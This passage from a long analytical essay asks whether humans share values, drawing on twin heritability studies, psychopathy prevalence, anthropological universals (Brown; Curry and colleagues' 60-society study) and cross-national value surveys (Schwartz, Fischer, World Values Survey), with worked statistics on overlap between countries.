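Whole populations might also differ by degree. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (Sotala, 2010) challenged the idea of psychological unity by summarizing Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's book *The 10,000 Year Explosion*. Cochran and Harpending accept that 50,000 years is probably too short for new complex adaptations, but argue that minor ones can spread quickly and have powerful effects. For instance, about 80% of people in central and northern Europe now have the gene for lactose tolerance, which nobody there had 7,000 to 8,000 years ago.

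Tooby and Cosmides emphasized that 85% of human genetic variation lies within local groups. Cochran and Harpending reply that 70% of the genetic variation in dogs lies within breeds, although breeds differ obviously in behaviour. Many small genetic differences can push a trait in the same direction, so groups can differ on average in that trait even if little genetic variation lies between them. But dogs are a poor guide to how large such differences are in humans, because breeders deliberately selected dogs for behaviour. The evidence about lactose tolerance concerns digestion, and for human minds Cochran and Harpending rely largely on selection pressures that they postulate. Tooby and Cosmides also allowed that some traits, such as the best threshold for anger, might vary slightly from place to place.

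### The heritability of values

Researchers estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who have virtually the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* reports a correlation in cooperativeness of 0.59 between identical twins (423 pairs) and 0.40 between fraternal twins (408 pairs). Doubling the difference gives the simplest estimate of heritability, 0.38. Researchers attribute the rest of the identical twins' correlation, 0.21, to the environment they share, such as their family. The remaining 0.41 of the variation comes from experiences the twins do not share and from measurement error.

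The same study puts heritability at 0.29 for self-directedness and 0.40 for self-transcendence. These scales measure character, which overlaps with values but is not identical to them. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for cooperativeness of 0.19 to 0.57. Concern for the environment is closer to a value in the sense used here. *The winding roads to adulthood*, a twin study of people entering adult life, estimated its heritability at 0.53, compared with an average of 0.34 for all the traits and life outcomes in the study.

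Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, gave each person a score based on many gene variants associated with neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant emotions. The relation between this score and people's values followed a wave around Schwartz's circle, which is consistent with his theory. Zacharopoulos and colleagues also note that earlier twin studies had found genetic influences common to values and personality.

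A genetic difference can affect a person's values indirectly, through other traits, so none of this means that there is a gene for environmentalism. Tooby and Cosmides call one version of this indirect effect "reactive heritability". Suppose everyone has the same mechanism, which makes them aggressive when aggression is likely to succeed. Large, strong people will then be more aggressive, and aggressiveness will be heritable because size and strength are. In the same way, people who are prone to anxiety may come to care more about security.

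Heritability also can't be used to identify which values people share. If everyone cared equally about their children's safety, the heritability of that concern would be zero, whether it came from genes or upbringing. A heritability of 0.4 means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in a value within one population, under the conditions in which its members grew up. If schools began to teach some children to care about the environment and others not to, the heritability of environmental concern would probably fall, even though nobody's genes had changed.

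### Shared machinery that teaches different values

If the argument from recombination is sound, it supports the view that nearly everyone has the same complex mental machinery, but part of that machinery is for learning from other people. Tooby and Cosmides illustrate this with the theory that girls learn how to behave as girls by watching their parents. The theory depends on girls having a mechanism that counts how often each parent does various things, compares the totals, and leads them to imitate what their mothers do more often than their fathers do.

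Suppose this mechanism is at work in two villages. In one, most of the women trade at the market and most of the men look after the old. In the other, these roles are reversed. A girl in the first village learns to admire enterprise, and a girl in the second learns to admire care. Their values differ because the same mechanism is working properly in both villages. The argument about genes does not imply that the girls would ever agree on which matters more.

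Some of the content of human values may also be universal. Tooby and Cosmides expected people to vary less in matters that strongly affected reproduction during human evolution. People disagree more about clothing and religion than about whether to keep breathing, whether sex is attractive or whether to avoid pain. This gives some reason to expect people to value many of the same things, especially those involving the body. It is weaker evidence that they rank those things the same way, since people also fast, take vows of celibacy and die for their religion.

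Selection favours machinery that helped people's ancestors or their relatives leave more descendants, whether or not it makes people happy or helps them get along. The main example in Tooby and Cosmides's paper is sexual jealousy, which they believe is a specialized mechanism present in everyone, with somewhat different forms in men and women. If they are right, jealousy is part of the panhuman layer, but the value it supports is agent-relative. Each person wants to keep their own partner, so the same mechanism can make two people enemies.

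What everyone has in common can sometimes show that one party to a moral dispute is wrong, because people can misjudge what would satisfy a concern they share. Another reader of *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* drew the more sweeping conclusion that it never can, since no human could hold a moral position that really was contrary to human nature. But if two parents both want to prevent disease and disagree about a vaccine, one of them may be mistaken by the standard of their common aim. Their shared psychology gives them no such standard when they disagree about how much health matters compared with obedience to God.

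### Psychopathy and the 99% threshold

The ability to feel remorse or pity is an obvious candidate for the panhuman layer, and psychopathy is a good test case. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include a lack of remorse, shallow emotions and behaviour that breaks social or legal norms. If psychopaths lack this ability altogether and make up more than 1% of the population, the ability falls short of Yudkowsky's threshold.

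Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 16 samples containing 11,497 adults and estimated the prevalence at 4.5%. With the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, the most widely accepted instrument, the estimate was 1.2%. On these assumptions, between 95.5% and 98.8% of people would have the ability, so it would fail the test either clearly or narrowly.

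The lower figure is too uncertain to settle the matter. In a sample of 1,000 people, the difference between 1% and 1.2% is two people. One of the samples assessed with the checklist consisted of 203 American managers and executives, a group in which psychopathy appears to be more common. Another, of 224 Canadian men, excluded anyone with antisocial personality disorder, which would tend to lower the figure. Definitions matter even more than samples. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* cites published estimates of 6%, 12% and 21% for particular groups.

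These figures also don't measure how many people lack remorse. The checklist has 20 items and is scored from 0 to 40, and a diagnosis usually requires at least 30. Some items concern juvenile delinquency and breaking the terms of parole, so a remorseless person with a clean record could score below 30, while someone with a long criminal history who sometimes feels remorse could score above it. Sanz-García and colleagues also report growing evidence that psychopathy is an extreme form of normal personality, different in degree. If so, psychopaths may have the same psychological mechanisms as everyone else, but much less active, and the ability to feel remorse could still be universal among humans.

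This reading fits the evolutionary argument. Tooby and Cosmides expected the complete absence of a mental organ to be about as rare as the absence of a pancreas, so it would be surprising if one person in 80 had no machinery for remorse. But this reading also makes the threshold easier to pass. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that pity varies from nothing to some unknown maximum, and that we can't infer how much pity a particular person will feel from the fact that everyone has the mechanism.

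One could instead exclude psychopaths, since the threshold applies only to people without neurological disorders. That would be reasonable if doctors could identify the disorder independently, for example by finding a mutation or injury that had disabled the mechanism. But if the only sign of the disorder is a lack of remorse, the test is circular, because it excludes anyone who might have counted against the claim. Whether psychopaths are excluded or placed at the bottom of the Gaussian layer, they may still give a stranger's suffering almost no weight when they decide what to do.

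## What is found in every society

Evolutionary theory suggests that people share complex mental machinery, but it does not predict which values they have in common. Anthropologists study that question by comparing societies. A human universal is a trait or practice that appears in every known society. Examples in Antweiler's *Cosmopolitanism and Pancultural Universals* (2015) include music, wedding rites, weather forecasting and nepotism.

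Universals are traits of societies, and individual members may lack them. Every society has music, but some people neither make it nor like it. Partly for this reason, Antweiler warns against equating universals with human nature. Suppose 70% of adults in every society admire bravery and the other 30% privately think it foolish. Praise for bravery could then be a human universal, but only 70% of adults would hold the value, far short of Yudkowsky's threshold of 99% of individuals.

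### Donald Brown's list

The anthropologist George Peter Murdock drew up a list of 73 universals in 1945. The best-known later list is in Donald Brown's book *Human Universals* (1991). Several of Brown's entries bear on values, including moral ideas about reciprocity, generosity, empathy, hospitality, sexual modesty and property, and a ban on murder. Brown distinguished several kinds of universal:

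- An *absolute universal* appears in every known society.
- A *near universal* has a few exceptions. Making fire is one, because a few peoples reportedly used fire without knowing how to make it.
- A *conditional universal* has the form "if a society has this, it also has that". If a society prefers one hand for greetings and oaths, for instance, it prefers the right.
- A *statistical universal* appears in unrelated societies more often than chance would explain. Many unrelated languages name the pupil of the eye after a little person, presumably because people see a small reflection of themselves there.

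A single exception refutes an absolute universal, but no researcher can examine every society. Antweiler puts the number of present-day cultures at roughly 5,000 to 6,700, and the record of past ones is fragmentary. Researchers therefore rely on samples, and a good sample needs societies that did not copy one another. Ten villages that all converted to the same religion provide little more evidence than one. Anthropologists call this lack of independence Galton's problem.

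Psychologists face the same difficulty while working with far fewer societies. In *An Interview with Steven Heine*, Aamodt asked Heine, a psychologist, how many cultures it would take to make a universal credible. Heine answered that similar responses in two very different cultures were a good start. He recalled that Paul Ekman had found that people from Western cultures agreed about facial expressions, and that critics had suggested they learned this from watching one another.

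Brown's list is not a test of this kind. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) point out in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* that his book contains no data, and they treat the list's moral entries as hypotheses.

### Having a capacity and using it alike

Even when a psychological trait is well documented as universal, people may use it in very different ways. In *Psychological Universals* (2005), Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine separated four levels, each stricter than the last, so evidence for one does not establish the next. Disgust, for example, would be a nonuniversal if people in some cultures could not feel it. It would be an existential universal if everyone could feel it, but one society used it mainly to avoid spoiled food and another mainly to keep castes apart. It would be a functional universal if all societies used it for the same purpose but to different degrees, and an accessibility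 universal if the degree was also the same.

### Seven cooperative behaviours in 60 societies

Curry and colleagues set out to supply the missing data on morality. They start from the theory of morality-as-cooperation, which holds that morals are solutions to recurring problems of working together. Game theory distinguishes several types of interaction in which both sides can gain. Relatives can help one another, groups can coordinate, and people can trade favours. Rivals can avoid a damaging fight by displaying their strength so that the weaker one yields, by dividing what they both want, or by leaving it with whoever had it first.

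From this list Curry and colleagues derive seven behaviours and predict that people will consider each morally good wherever it arises. They allow an exception when the behaviour obstructs some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves are loyal to each other while robbing a bank. The prediction resembles one of Brown's conditional universals because it applies to societies that face the relevant problem.

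They tested it on ethnographies, which are anthropologists' detailed accounts of particular peoples. They used texts from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive, on a random sample of 60 well-documented societies in six regions, chosen to reduce Galton's problem. The archive held at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language had lived there for more than a year.

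Subject headings and keyword searches produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read them all and picked out 1,426 as relevant. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then judged those. The three discussed their disagreements until they all agreed. This left 962 observations of a behaviour that people considered good or bad, and in 961 of them people considered it good.

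| Behaviour | Paragraphs calling it good | Societies with such a paragraph | Share of the 60 | Upper limit on societies that reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 | 90% | 5% |
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 | 78% | 6% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 | 73% | 7% |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 | 72% | 7% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 | 58% | 8% |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 | 53% | 9% |
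| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 | 15% | 28% |

The last column was calculated for this report from Curry and colleagues' counts, using a standard method. If a share *p* of all societies rejected a behaviour, the chance of finding none among *n* randomly chosen societies would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For property, *n* is 54, so a sample with no rejections would be unlikely if more than about one society in twenty rejected it. For dividing disputed resources, *n* is only 9, so more than a quarter of societies could reject it and a sample with no rejections would still not be very surprising. The calculation assumes that the societies are independent and that ethnographers report rejection as readily as approval.

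The figure for fairness is low partly because Curry and colleagues counted sharing as fairness only when it settled or prevented a dispute. The third coder found fairness in 148 paragraphs where the other two did not, because that coder had included sharing in general. Curry and colleagues saw plenty of praise for generosity, but often could not tell whether people were sharing with relatives, friends or everyone.

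The only contrary observation came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who according to one ethnographer admired open theft because it showed that the thief did not fear others. Seven other paragraphs reported that the Chuuk approved of respecting property. Curry and colleagues suggest that a display of dominance had overridden respect for property in this case. That is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result. If any exception can be attributed to a competing form of cooperation, it takes more than one to count against the theory.

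### What silence in an ethnography shows

Seven behaviours and 60 societies made 420 cases in which the coders could have found approval. They found it in 264 and found nothing in the other 156. They found approval of all seven behaviours among the Libyan Bedouin, but of only one each among the Somali and the Khasi.

A blank may only mean that the ethnographer was interested in something else. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to have more of the seven values recorded, with a correlation of 0.43. Curry and colleagues infer that much of the variation comes from uneven coverage. But in a simple linear model, a correlation of that size means the number of paragraphs accounts for only about 18% of the variation. The rest may partly reflect which topics ethnographers chose and partly reflect real differences between societies.

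A contributor to LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, suggests that anthropologists may also fail to mention most of the traits on Brown's list because they are so common. This may well be true, but the silence is not evidence that a trait is universal, since an ethnographer would also not mention a value that the people did not have.

When ethnographies don't record a people's moral view of a behaviour, that is better evidence that the people do not condemn it than that they approve of it. An anthropologist would almost certainly have written about a people that despised mothers for feeding their children, but would be much more likely to overlook that a people had no moral view about compromise. When a reviewer asked about such indifference, Curry and colleagues answered that they had not coded it but would have noticed any explicit case, and that there were none.

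Their coding rules also favoured finding approval. The mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" counted as a sign that people considered the behaviour good, although an anthropologist might use these phrases just to describe who owns what. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in divine punishment in 15 cultures, warns more generally that databases of this kind often have systematic gaps, may sample unrepresentative groups, and can use outdated categories.

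Earlier researchers sometimes recorded absence as well as presence, and their results look less uniform. Curry and colleagues cite one dataset in which private property is recognized in 70 of 84 cultures with information, and another in which loyalty to the local community is at least moderate in 77 of 83. By these codings, both would be near universals.

### Counting moral words in 256 societies

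Reading thousands of paragraphs by hand is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer program to extend the work to another 196 societies, for a total of 256. The program counts how many words in a text belong to each of several categories. For each of the seven values, the researchers built one list of words for the virtue, such as words describing loyalty, and another for the corresponding vice.

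The researchers began with their own suggestions and those of five colleagues, which yielded 371 entries for virtues and 148 for vices. They left out ambiguous words like "own", which can refer to property but also appears in "her own family". They then used a large database of English to find related words. The database returned many synonyms, and it listed "member" as a word for the male genitals as well as for someone who belongs to a group, so two of the researchers checked every entry for relevance.

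Alfano and colleagues again found most of the seven values in most societies and in all regions, with minor differences by region and by how people obtained their food. They considered their method valid because the word counts agreed well enough with the earlier hand-coding. The results for bravery are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the new category included generosity.

Word counts can measure how often a text mentions loyalty, which the first study could not do, but they are a poor way to find a society that rejects loyalty. The sentence "these people see no virtue in loyalty" contains the same moral words as a sentence praising loyalty. The larger study therefore adds more evidence that the seven topics are widespread than that people everywhere approve of the behaviours. It is also not fully independent of the first study, since its 256 societies include the original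 60 and Curry worked on both.

### Morals that may not concern cooperation

Neither study can show that cooperation is all there is to morality, because the researchers looked only for the seven behaviours they had chosen. Curry and colleagues mention finding other moral concerns in the ethnographies, including honesty, hard work, chastity, hospitality and some forms of purity.

In a comment published with their article, the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that people everywhere also have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead. He doubted that anyone outraged by a man having sex with a pig was objecting to a failure to cooperate. He also thought that a rule against unprovoked hitting might be more basic to morality than respect for possessions, since even babies seem to disapprove of such hitting. Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, argued that some moral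 rules can prevent people from helping one another, such as the Indian prohibition on killing cows and widespread bans on selling kidneys. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also objects that the theory neglects disgust.

Curry and colleagues replied that many of these rules may concern cooperation after all. Infidelity breaks an agreement between partners, and a taboo on killing cows may mark membership of a group. They say hitting is wrong as battery but acceptable as punishment or self-defence, which suggests that harm as such is not the basic category. Their explanation of the taboo on bestiality, that the act suggests a man cannot attract a mate, is much less convincing. The philosopher David Wong, who also commented, suspected that the concept of cooperation was too broad to determine which behaviour suits which conditions.

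Bloom also asked how the theory would account for anarchists, who reject deference, or utilitarians, who seek the greatest total welfare and may give relatives no special weight. Curry and colleagues called such people outliers and took their absence from the survey as evidence that they do not represent humanity. But ethnographers usually describe what a people as a whole approves of, so they could easily leave out dissenters. A 2018 article in TVOL, an online magazine about evolution, goes further and claims that "everyone agrees" that cooperating is right. The study coded whole societies, so it does not support a claim about everyone in them.

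### Universals and vagueness

A more serious objection is that researchers can make almost any value universal by defining it loosely. "Every society restricts killing", for example, leaves open whether people may kill enemies, thieves, slaves, unfaithful spouses or newborn babies, which are the cases societies disagree about. "Every society forbids murder" is no better if murder just means killing that the society considers unjustified.

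An invented example shows how little such a statement can rule out. Suppose there are ten kinds of killing, one of which is killing a neighbour without provocation, and a society either permits or forbids each. There are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible codes. "Every society forbids some killing" rules out only the code that permits all ten, whereas "Every society forbids killing a neighbour without provocation" would rule out 512.

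The seven cooperative values have the same weakness. In the codebook for the 60 societies, taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologizes both count as reciprocity, so a people that demands vengeance and a people that demands forgiveness would both be evidence for the same universal. The agreement disappears under a narrower definition. In a survey of 168 societies that Curry and colleagues cite, vengeance by a kin group was legitimate in 90 (54%) and a moral duty in only 38 (23%).

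The codebook's entry on theft similarly requires people not to steal "from your group at least", so a society that admired raids on its neighbours could still count as respecting property. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that societies differed considerably in who could own what, and they mention other people among the possible possessions. Fairness covers both equal shares and shares in proportion to effort, which can favour different people in the same dispute. As with the minimum score for the village fund, a looser standard lengthens the list of shared values but makes it less useful for making choices.

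Still, a vague universal can rule out something important. If the results hold, no society teaches that it is good to neglect one's children, betray one's companions or run from danger, unless some other consideration makes it so. This contradicts the philosopher John Locke, who wrote in 1690 that almost every moral principle was condemned by whole societies somewhere. Travellers and historians who read that some people see nothing wrong with theft also have reason to suspect that those people distinguish between stealing from neighbours and stealing from outsiders.

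These universals do not provide a ranking of values. Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a value was present and could not measure how strongly people held it. They had the impression that some societies put family before the group and others did the reverse, and that a duty of revenge could be overwhelming in one place and give way to group harmony in another. In Norenzayan and Heine's terms, the evidence does not establish an accessibility universal.

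Some of the best-documented universals are also agent-relative. The codebook counts favouring one's own family, favouring one's own group and going to war to defend it as moral behaviour. Two peoples who both praise loyalty may kill each other because of it. This kind of partiality could defeat equal shares in Yudkowsky's superposition. The ethnographies contain much more evidence of approval for helping one's group than for dividing disputed goods fairly, partly because the definition of fairness is narrow.

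### Universal without being innate

Every society may have a practice because people are born with a tendency towards it, because it spread from one society to another, or because all societies face the same problem. Nearly every people makes fire, though nobody is born knowing how. Fire keeps people warm and cooks their food in every climate, and children can learn to make it from their parents.

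Antweiler describes the sociologist Talcott Parsons's argument that complex societies develop similar institutions, such as money and administrative bureaucracy. A village can rely on kinship to organize much of its life, but a state with millions of inhabitants needs officials who deal with strangers. Two states could invent such institutions separately without any change in their citizens' genes.

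The theory of morality-as-cooperation is compatible with all of these explanations. Alfano and colleagues say the theory is about what morals do, and they compare morals to eating utensils, which differ from place to place but serve the same purpose. People might respect possessions because of an inborn feeling, because their parents taught them to, or because a court would punish them otherwise. Finding the behaviour in 54 societies does not show which of these explanations is right.

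Shared problems are probably not the whole explanation either. Bloom notes that rats and dogs cooperate too, but presumably have no idea of duty. Something about human minds must explain why people consider a cheat wicked and not just inconvenient. This capacity for moral judgment is a better candidate for what all people share than any particular rule about debts or property.

Curry and colleagues also suggest testing whether each type of morality is moderately heritable, as they predict it should be if people have separate innate mechanisms for the seven types of cooperation. As with the twin studies of character, however, a positive result would be about differences between people and would not show that everyone is born caring about loyalty or fairness.

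The distinction also affects how long a universal is likely to last. Curry and colleagues expect societies to give more weight to the types of cooperation that benefit them most. If people praise bravery mainly because their neighbours raid them, several generations of peace may weaken that value without any change in human nature.

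## How much value priorities vary within and between countries

The ethnographic studies recorded whether a people approved of loyalty or respect for property, but not how much its members valued one relative to the other. Psychologists come closer to measuring priorities by asking individuals to rate a long list of values, and many of their international comparisons rest on Schwartz's theory. With data from enough countries, researchers can check whether different nations rank values similarly and estimate how well a person's country predicts their priorities.

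### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz started from three requirements of human life: people have biological needs, must coordinate with one another, and need their groups to survive. He argued that people turn these requirements into conscious goals, which he sorted into ten values. In *Basic Human Values*, he writes that people in all cultures recognize these values.

| Value | Goal | Group |
|---|---|---|
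| Self-direction | independent thought and action | openness to change |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty and change | openness to change |
| Hedonism | pleasure | between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | success by social standards | self-enhancement |
| Power | control over people and resources | self-enhancement |
| Security | safety and stability | conservation |
| Conformity | obeying rules and not upsetting others | conservation |
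| Tradition | keeping up family, cultural or religious customs | conservation |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people close to oneself | self-transcendence |
| Universalism | the welfare of all people and of nature | self-transcendence |

The rows follow the order of Schwartz's circle, so universalism is also next to self-direction. Conservation is opposite openness to change, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. For example, a manager who wins promotion by taking credit for a friend's work puts achievement above benevolence.

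Researchers test the circle in a country by looking at which values go together. People who rate security highly should also tend to rate conformity highly and care less than others about stimulation. Two countries can pass this test even if one ranks security first and the other ranks it last. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) found that the answers fitted the expected structure well enough to be meaningful in all but six of 123 samples. To check for gaps in the list, researchers in 18 countries had added up to six values that mattered locally. The added values correlated with values of the expected type, and none pointed to an eleventh goal.

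Schwartz's original questionnaire lists 56 or 57 specific values, such as honesty or wealth, each with a short explanation. Respondents rate each one as a guiding principle in their own lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") through 0 (not important) to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Researchers then average the ratings of the specific values that belong to each of the ten broader values.

Rating abstract words on a nine-point scale is hard for people with little schooling, so Schwartz and others developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person in a sentence, such as "Obeying all the laws is important to her", and respondents say how much that person is like them. In *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values*, Schwartz, Melech and colleagues tested it on representative samples in South Africa and Italy and on 840 Ugandan girls aged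 13 to 14. In all three places, the values were related to one another much as the theory predicts.

### A ranking that most countries share

Schwartz and Bardi compared average ratings of ten values from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 countries. Benevolence came first, and self-direction and universalism tied for second. Security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and tradition followed in that order, and power came last. About 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries produced almost the same ranking, and so did about 19,000 students in 54 countries, although the students ranked achievement fourth.

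To see whether individual countries shared this order, Schwartz and Bardi correlated each country's ten averages with the averages of all the other countries. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the 13 countries, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students.

The main exceptions were the samples of black Africans, who rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low. Their mean correlation with the common ranking was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. Students in Fiji and the Philippines showed the same pattern. The questionnaire had worked poorly in some of these places, but careless answers can't fully explain the results, because the African samples agreed closely with one another (0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students). Schwartz and Bardi conjecture, but did not test, that conformity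 matters more in large households with several generations and little privacy.

The exceptions also reveal a weakness in the main comparison. Its only African sample was employed white people in one South African town, and its Chinese sample was 208 factory workers in Shanghai. Each country counted equally regardless of population, so an average of all living people could look different.

Value rankings can correlate highly and still differ substantially. The two North American student populations had a mean correlation of 0.93 with the common ranking. Yet students in the United States ranked hedonism third and universalism seventh, the reverse of the two values' positions among students worldwide. Agreement on benevolence at the top and power at the bottom contributes heavily to the correlation.

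Knowing the common ranking can also prevent mistakes about a particular country. Power comes last almost everywhere, so the fact that teachers in Singapore put it last is not evidence of an unusual dislike of authority. They were unusual in putting security first and self-direction only fifth.

Countries can have identical average priorities even when the people within them disagree. Suppose half the people in every country rate freedom 6 and safety 2, while the other half rate freedom 3 and safety 5. Every country would then average 4.5 for freedom and 3.5 for safety, so all countries would rank freedom first even though half the people in each put safety first.

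Schwartz and Bardi explain the common ranking by what societies need. Families and other close groups depend on cooperation, so parents and leaders encourage benevolence most. Societies also need people to work and solve problems, which favours self-direction, and must allow them some pleasure. Power comes last because people who pursue it often harm others. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the results, and it is very flexible. They attribute the middling rank of achievement to a compromise between the benefits of effort and the harm of rivalry, but the same reasons could have explained a higher or lower rank.

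### The share of variation between countries

To find out how much individuals differ, researchers divide the variance of their answers into two parts. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. One part comes from differences between country averages and the other from differences among people in the same country. The share that lies between countries is

between-country variance ÷ (between-country variance + within-country variance).

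Statisticians call this the intraclass correlation. At 0%, every country has the same average. At 100%, everyone within a country gives the same answer.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three datasets that measured values in different ways. One covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, another 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and the third 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries. Values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence were important everywhere, with little disagreement. Only conformity varied in a way that made it a good candidate for a value shared within a culture but not outside it.

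Fischer and Schwartz concluded that their results refute strong claims that culture determines values. The results do count against the idea that each country gives its citizens one distinctive set of priorities. But a country can contain many cultures, and what people learn from their religion, class or region may increase the variation within it. Differences between countries could also be small because parents everywhere teach the same values.

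How much values differ between countries depends heavily on the subject. In *Progressing Discourse from “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś examined answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Earlier estimates of how much variance culture explains had ranged from about 2% to 36%. In their main analysis, of 87,882 people in 59 countries, differences between countries accounted for an average of 31% of the variance in answers about sexuality, 26% for religion, 13% for economics, and 9% for science and technology. The importance of family varied very little between countries.

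Religion also stands out in Fischer and Schwartz's data. Palikot and colleagues report that about a quarter of the variation in how much people valued being devout was between countries. But no question in the World Values Survey varied more between countries than within them. Palikot and colleagues also grouped people by town, region and broad cultural zone, and the same subjects stood out each time.

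Given these figures, national averages describe people's values only modestly better than a global average does. If 10% of the variance in a value lies between countries, using each country's average instead of the world average reduces the squared error in predicting individuals by 10%.

### Economic preferences in 76 countries

Economists have made a similar comparison using the Global Preference Survey, which measures patience, willingness to take risks, trust, altruism, and the tendency to repay kindness and to punish unfairness. The full sample was 80,337 people in 76 countries, interviewed in 2012, according to *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries*, which uses part of the data. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Armin Falk and colleagues found that these preferences differ substantially between countries and even more within them.

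Patience varies between countries, but the differences are hard to establish. *Time preferences and COVID-19 vaccination uptake* reports that Falk and colleagues found people of European ancestry relatively patient, especially in Scandinavia, and South Americans relatively impatient. The paper's own data on vaccination confirmed the Scandinavian result but showed that Brazilians were impatient and Chileans very patient.

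Many of these preferences are not values in the sense used here. Someone who prefers $100 today to $150 next year may not value impatience for its own sake. Differences in patience fit better in Yudkowsky's Gaussian layer, because they are differences of degree in a trait everyone has.

Altruism is closer to a value, but an economic measure of it cannot replace a values questionnaire. Scharfbillig, Cieciuch and Davidov (2024), in *One and the same?*, gave both kinds of questions to 212 people in Poland and 127 students in Germany. They expected altruistic people to value benevolence and universalism more, and people willing to take risks to value security, conformity and tradition less. The links were generally in the predicted directions but only weak to moderate. Falk and colleagues' results therefore show that large variation within countries also appears outside Schwartz's questionnaires,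 but they do not independently confirm his ranking of values.

### Small differences across ten values

Suppose 10% of the variance in a value lies between countries, and ratings within every country follow bell curves of equal width. If the total variance is 1, the variance between countries is 0.1 and the variance within each is 0.9. For two countries chosen at random, the difference between their averages has a variance of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so its typical size is √0.2, or about 0.45. The standard deviation within each country is √0.9, or about 0.95. The two averages therefore typically differ by about 0.47 within-country standard deviations (0.45 / 0.95).

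The overlap is the area the two bell curves share. For a gap of *d* standard deviations, it equals 2Φ(−*d*/2), where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below *z*. With *d* = 0.47, the overlap is about 81%. If we draw one person from each country, the one from the country with the higher average has the higher rating only 63% of the time.

The same calculation for other shares gives the following results, where the last column is the chance of correctly guessing which of the two countries someone comes from:

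| Share of variance between countries | Typical gap in standard deviations | Overlap | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 92% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 81% | 59% |
| 26%, as for religion | 0.84 | 68% | 66% |
| 31%, as for sexuality | 0.95 | 64% | 68% |

Pure chance would give 50% correct guesses, so even a person's views on sexuality are a fairly poor guide to nationality.

If the two countries differ by 0.47 standard deviations on each of ten values, and the values are independent within each country, the total gap is √10 × 0.47, or about 1.49 standard deviations, because distances in several dimensions combine as in Pythagoras's theorem. The overlap would then fall to about 46%, and someone who knew a person's ten ratings could guess that person's country correctly 77% of the time. Cultures can therefore look different when whole profiles are compared, even though people look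 much alike on any one value in the same data.

The 46% overlap changes if the values are correlated, as real values are. Suppose every pair of values has a correlation of 0.3 within each country. If one country's average is higher on all ten values, the overlap is about 70%, because each value partly repeats the information in the others. If its average is higher on five and lower on five, the overlap falls to about 37%, because people in either country who are high on some values tend to be high on the others too, which makes a mixed pattern unusual.

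The usual way of scoring the questionnaires also prevents the value scores from being independent of each other. Because some people rate everything highly, Scharfbillig and colleagues followed Schwartz's instructions and subtracted each person's average rating from their scores. If the ten corrected scores must add up to zero, one can't be higher without another being lower. The scores then measure priorities and leave out how much a person cares about values in general.

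Random error also adds to the variance within countries, because people misread questions, hesitate between two answers or would answer differently next week. If half of the within-country variance in the example were error, the true share of variance between countries would be 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.45), or 18%, and the overlap on one value would be 74% instead of 81%. Low estimates of the differences between countries may therefore be partly due to unreliable answers.

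### Divergence since 1981

Social scientists have long disagreed about whether modernization makes national cultures more alike. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, examined survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. They found that values diverged globally over that period. Those emphasizing tolerance and self-expression diverged most sharply, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

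Countries can diverge while all moving in the same direction. If support for tolerance rises from 4 to 8 on a ten-point scale in one country and from 3 to 5 in another, both have become more tolerant, but the gap between them has grown from 1 to 3. Both might still rank tolerance above power throughout, so countries can diverge without changing how they rank values.

Jackson and Medvedev also found that neighbouring countries had become more alike. Countries with similar incomes per person held similar values throughout the 40 years, but geographical closeness predicted similarity increasingly well. If both trends continue, a single description of humanity will fit less well, and separate descriptions of a few large regions will fit better.

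Economic preferences may instead be converging. *Gender gaps in patience, risk-taking, trust, and prosociality* (2026) cites recent evidence that they are more similar worldwide among people born later, and reports that differences between men and women are also smaller in younger cohorts. But when researchers interview everyone in the same year, as in the Global Preference Survey, people born later are also younger, so their greater similarity could mean that preferences are converging or that people become less alike as they age.

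### Whether the questions mean the same thing everywhere

National averages are comparable only if the questionnaire works the same way in each country, a requirement that researchers call measurement invariance. A simple model of one person's answer *x* to one question is

*x* = *τ* + *λη* + error,

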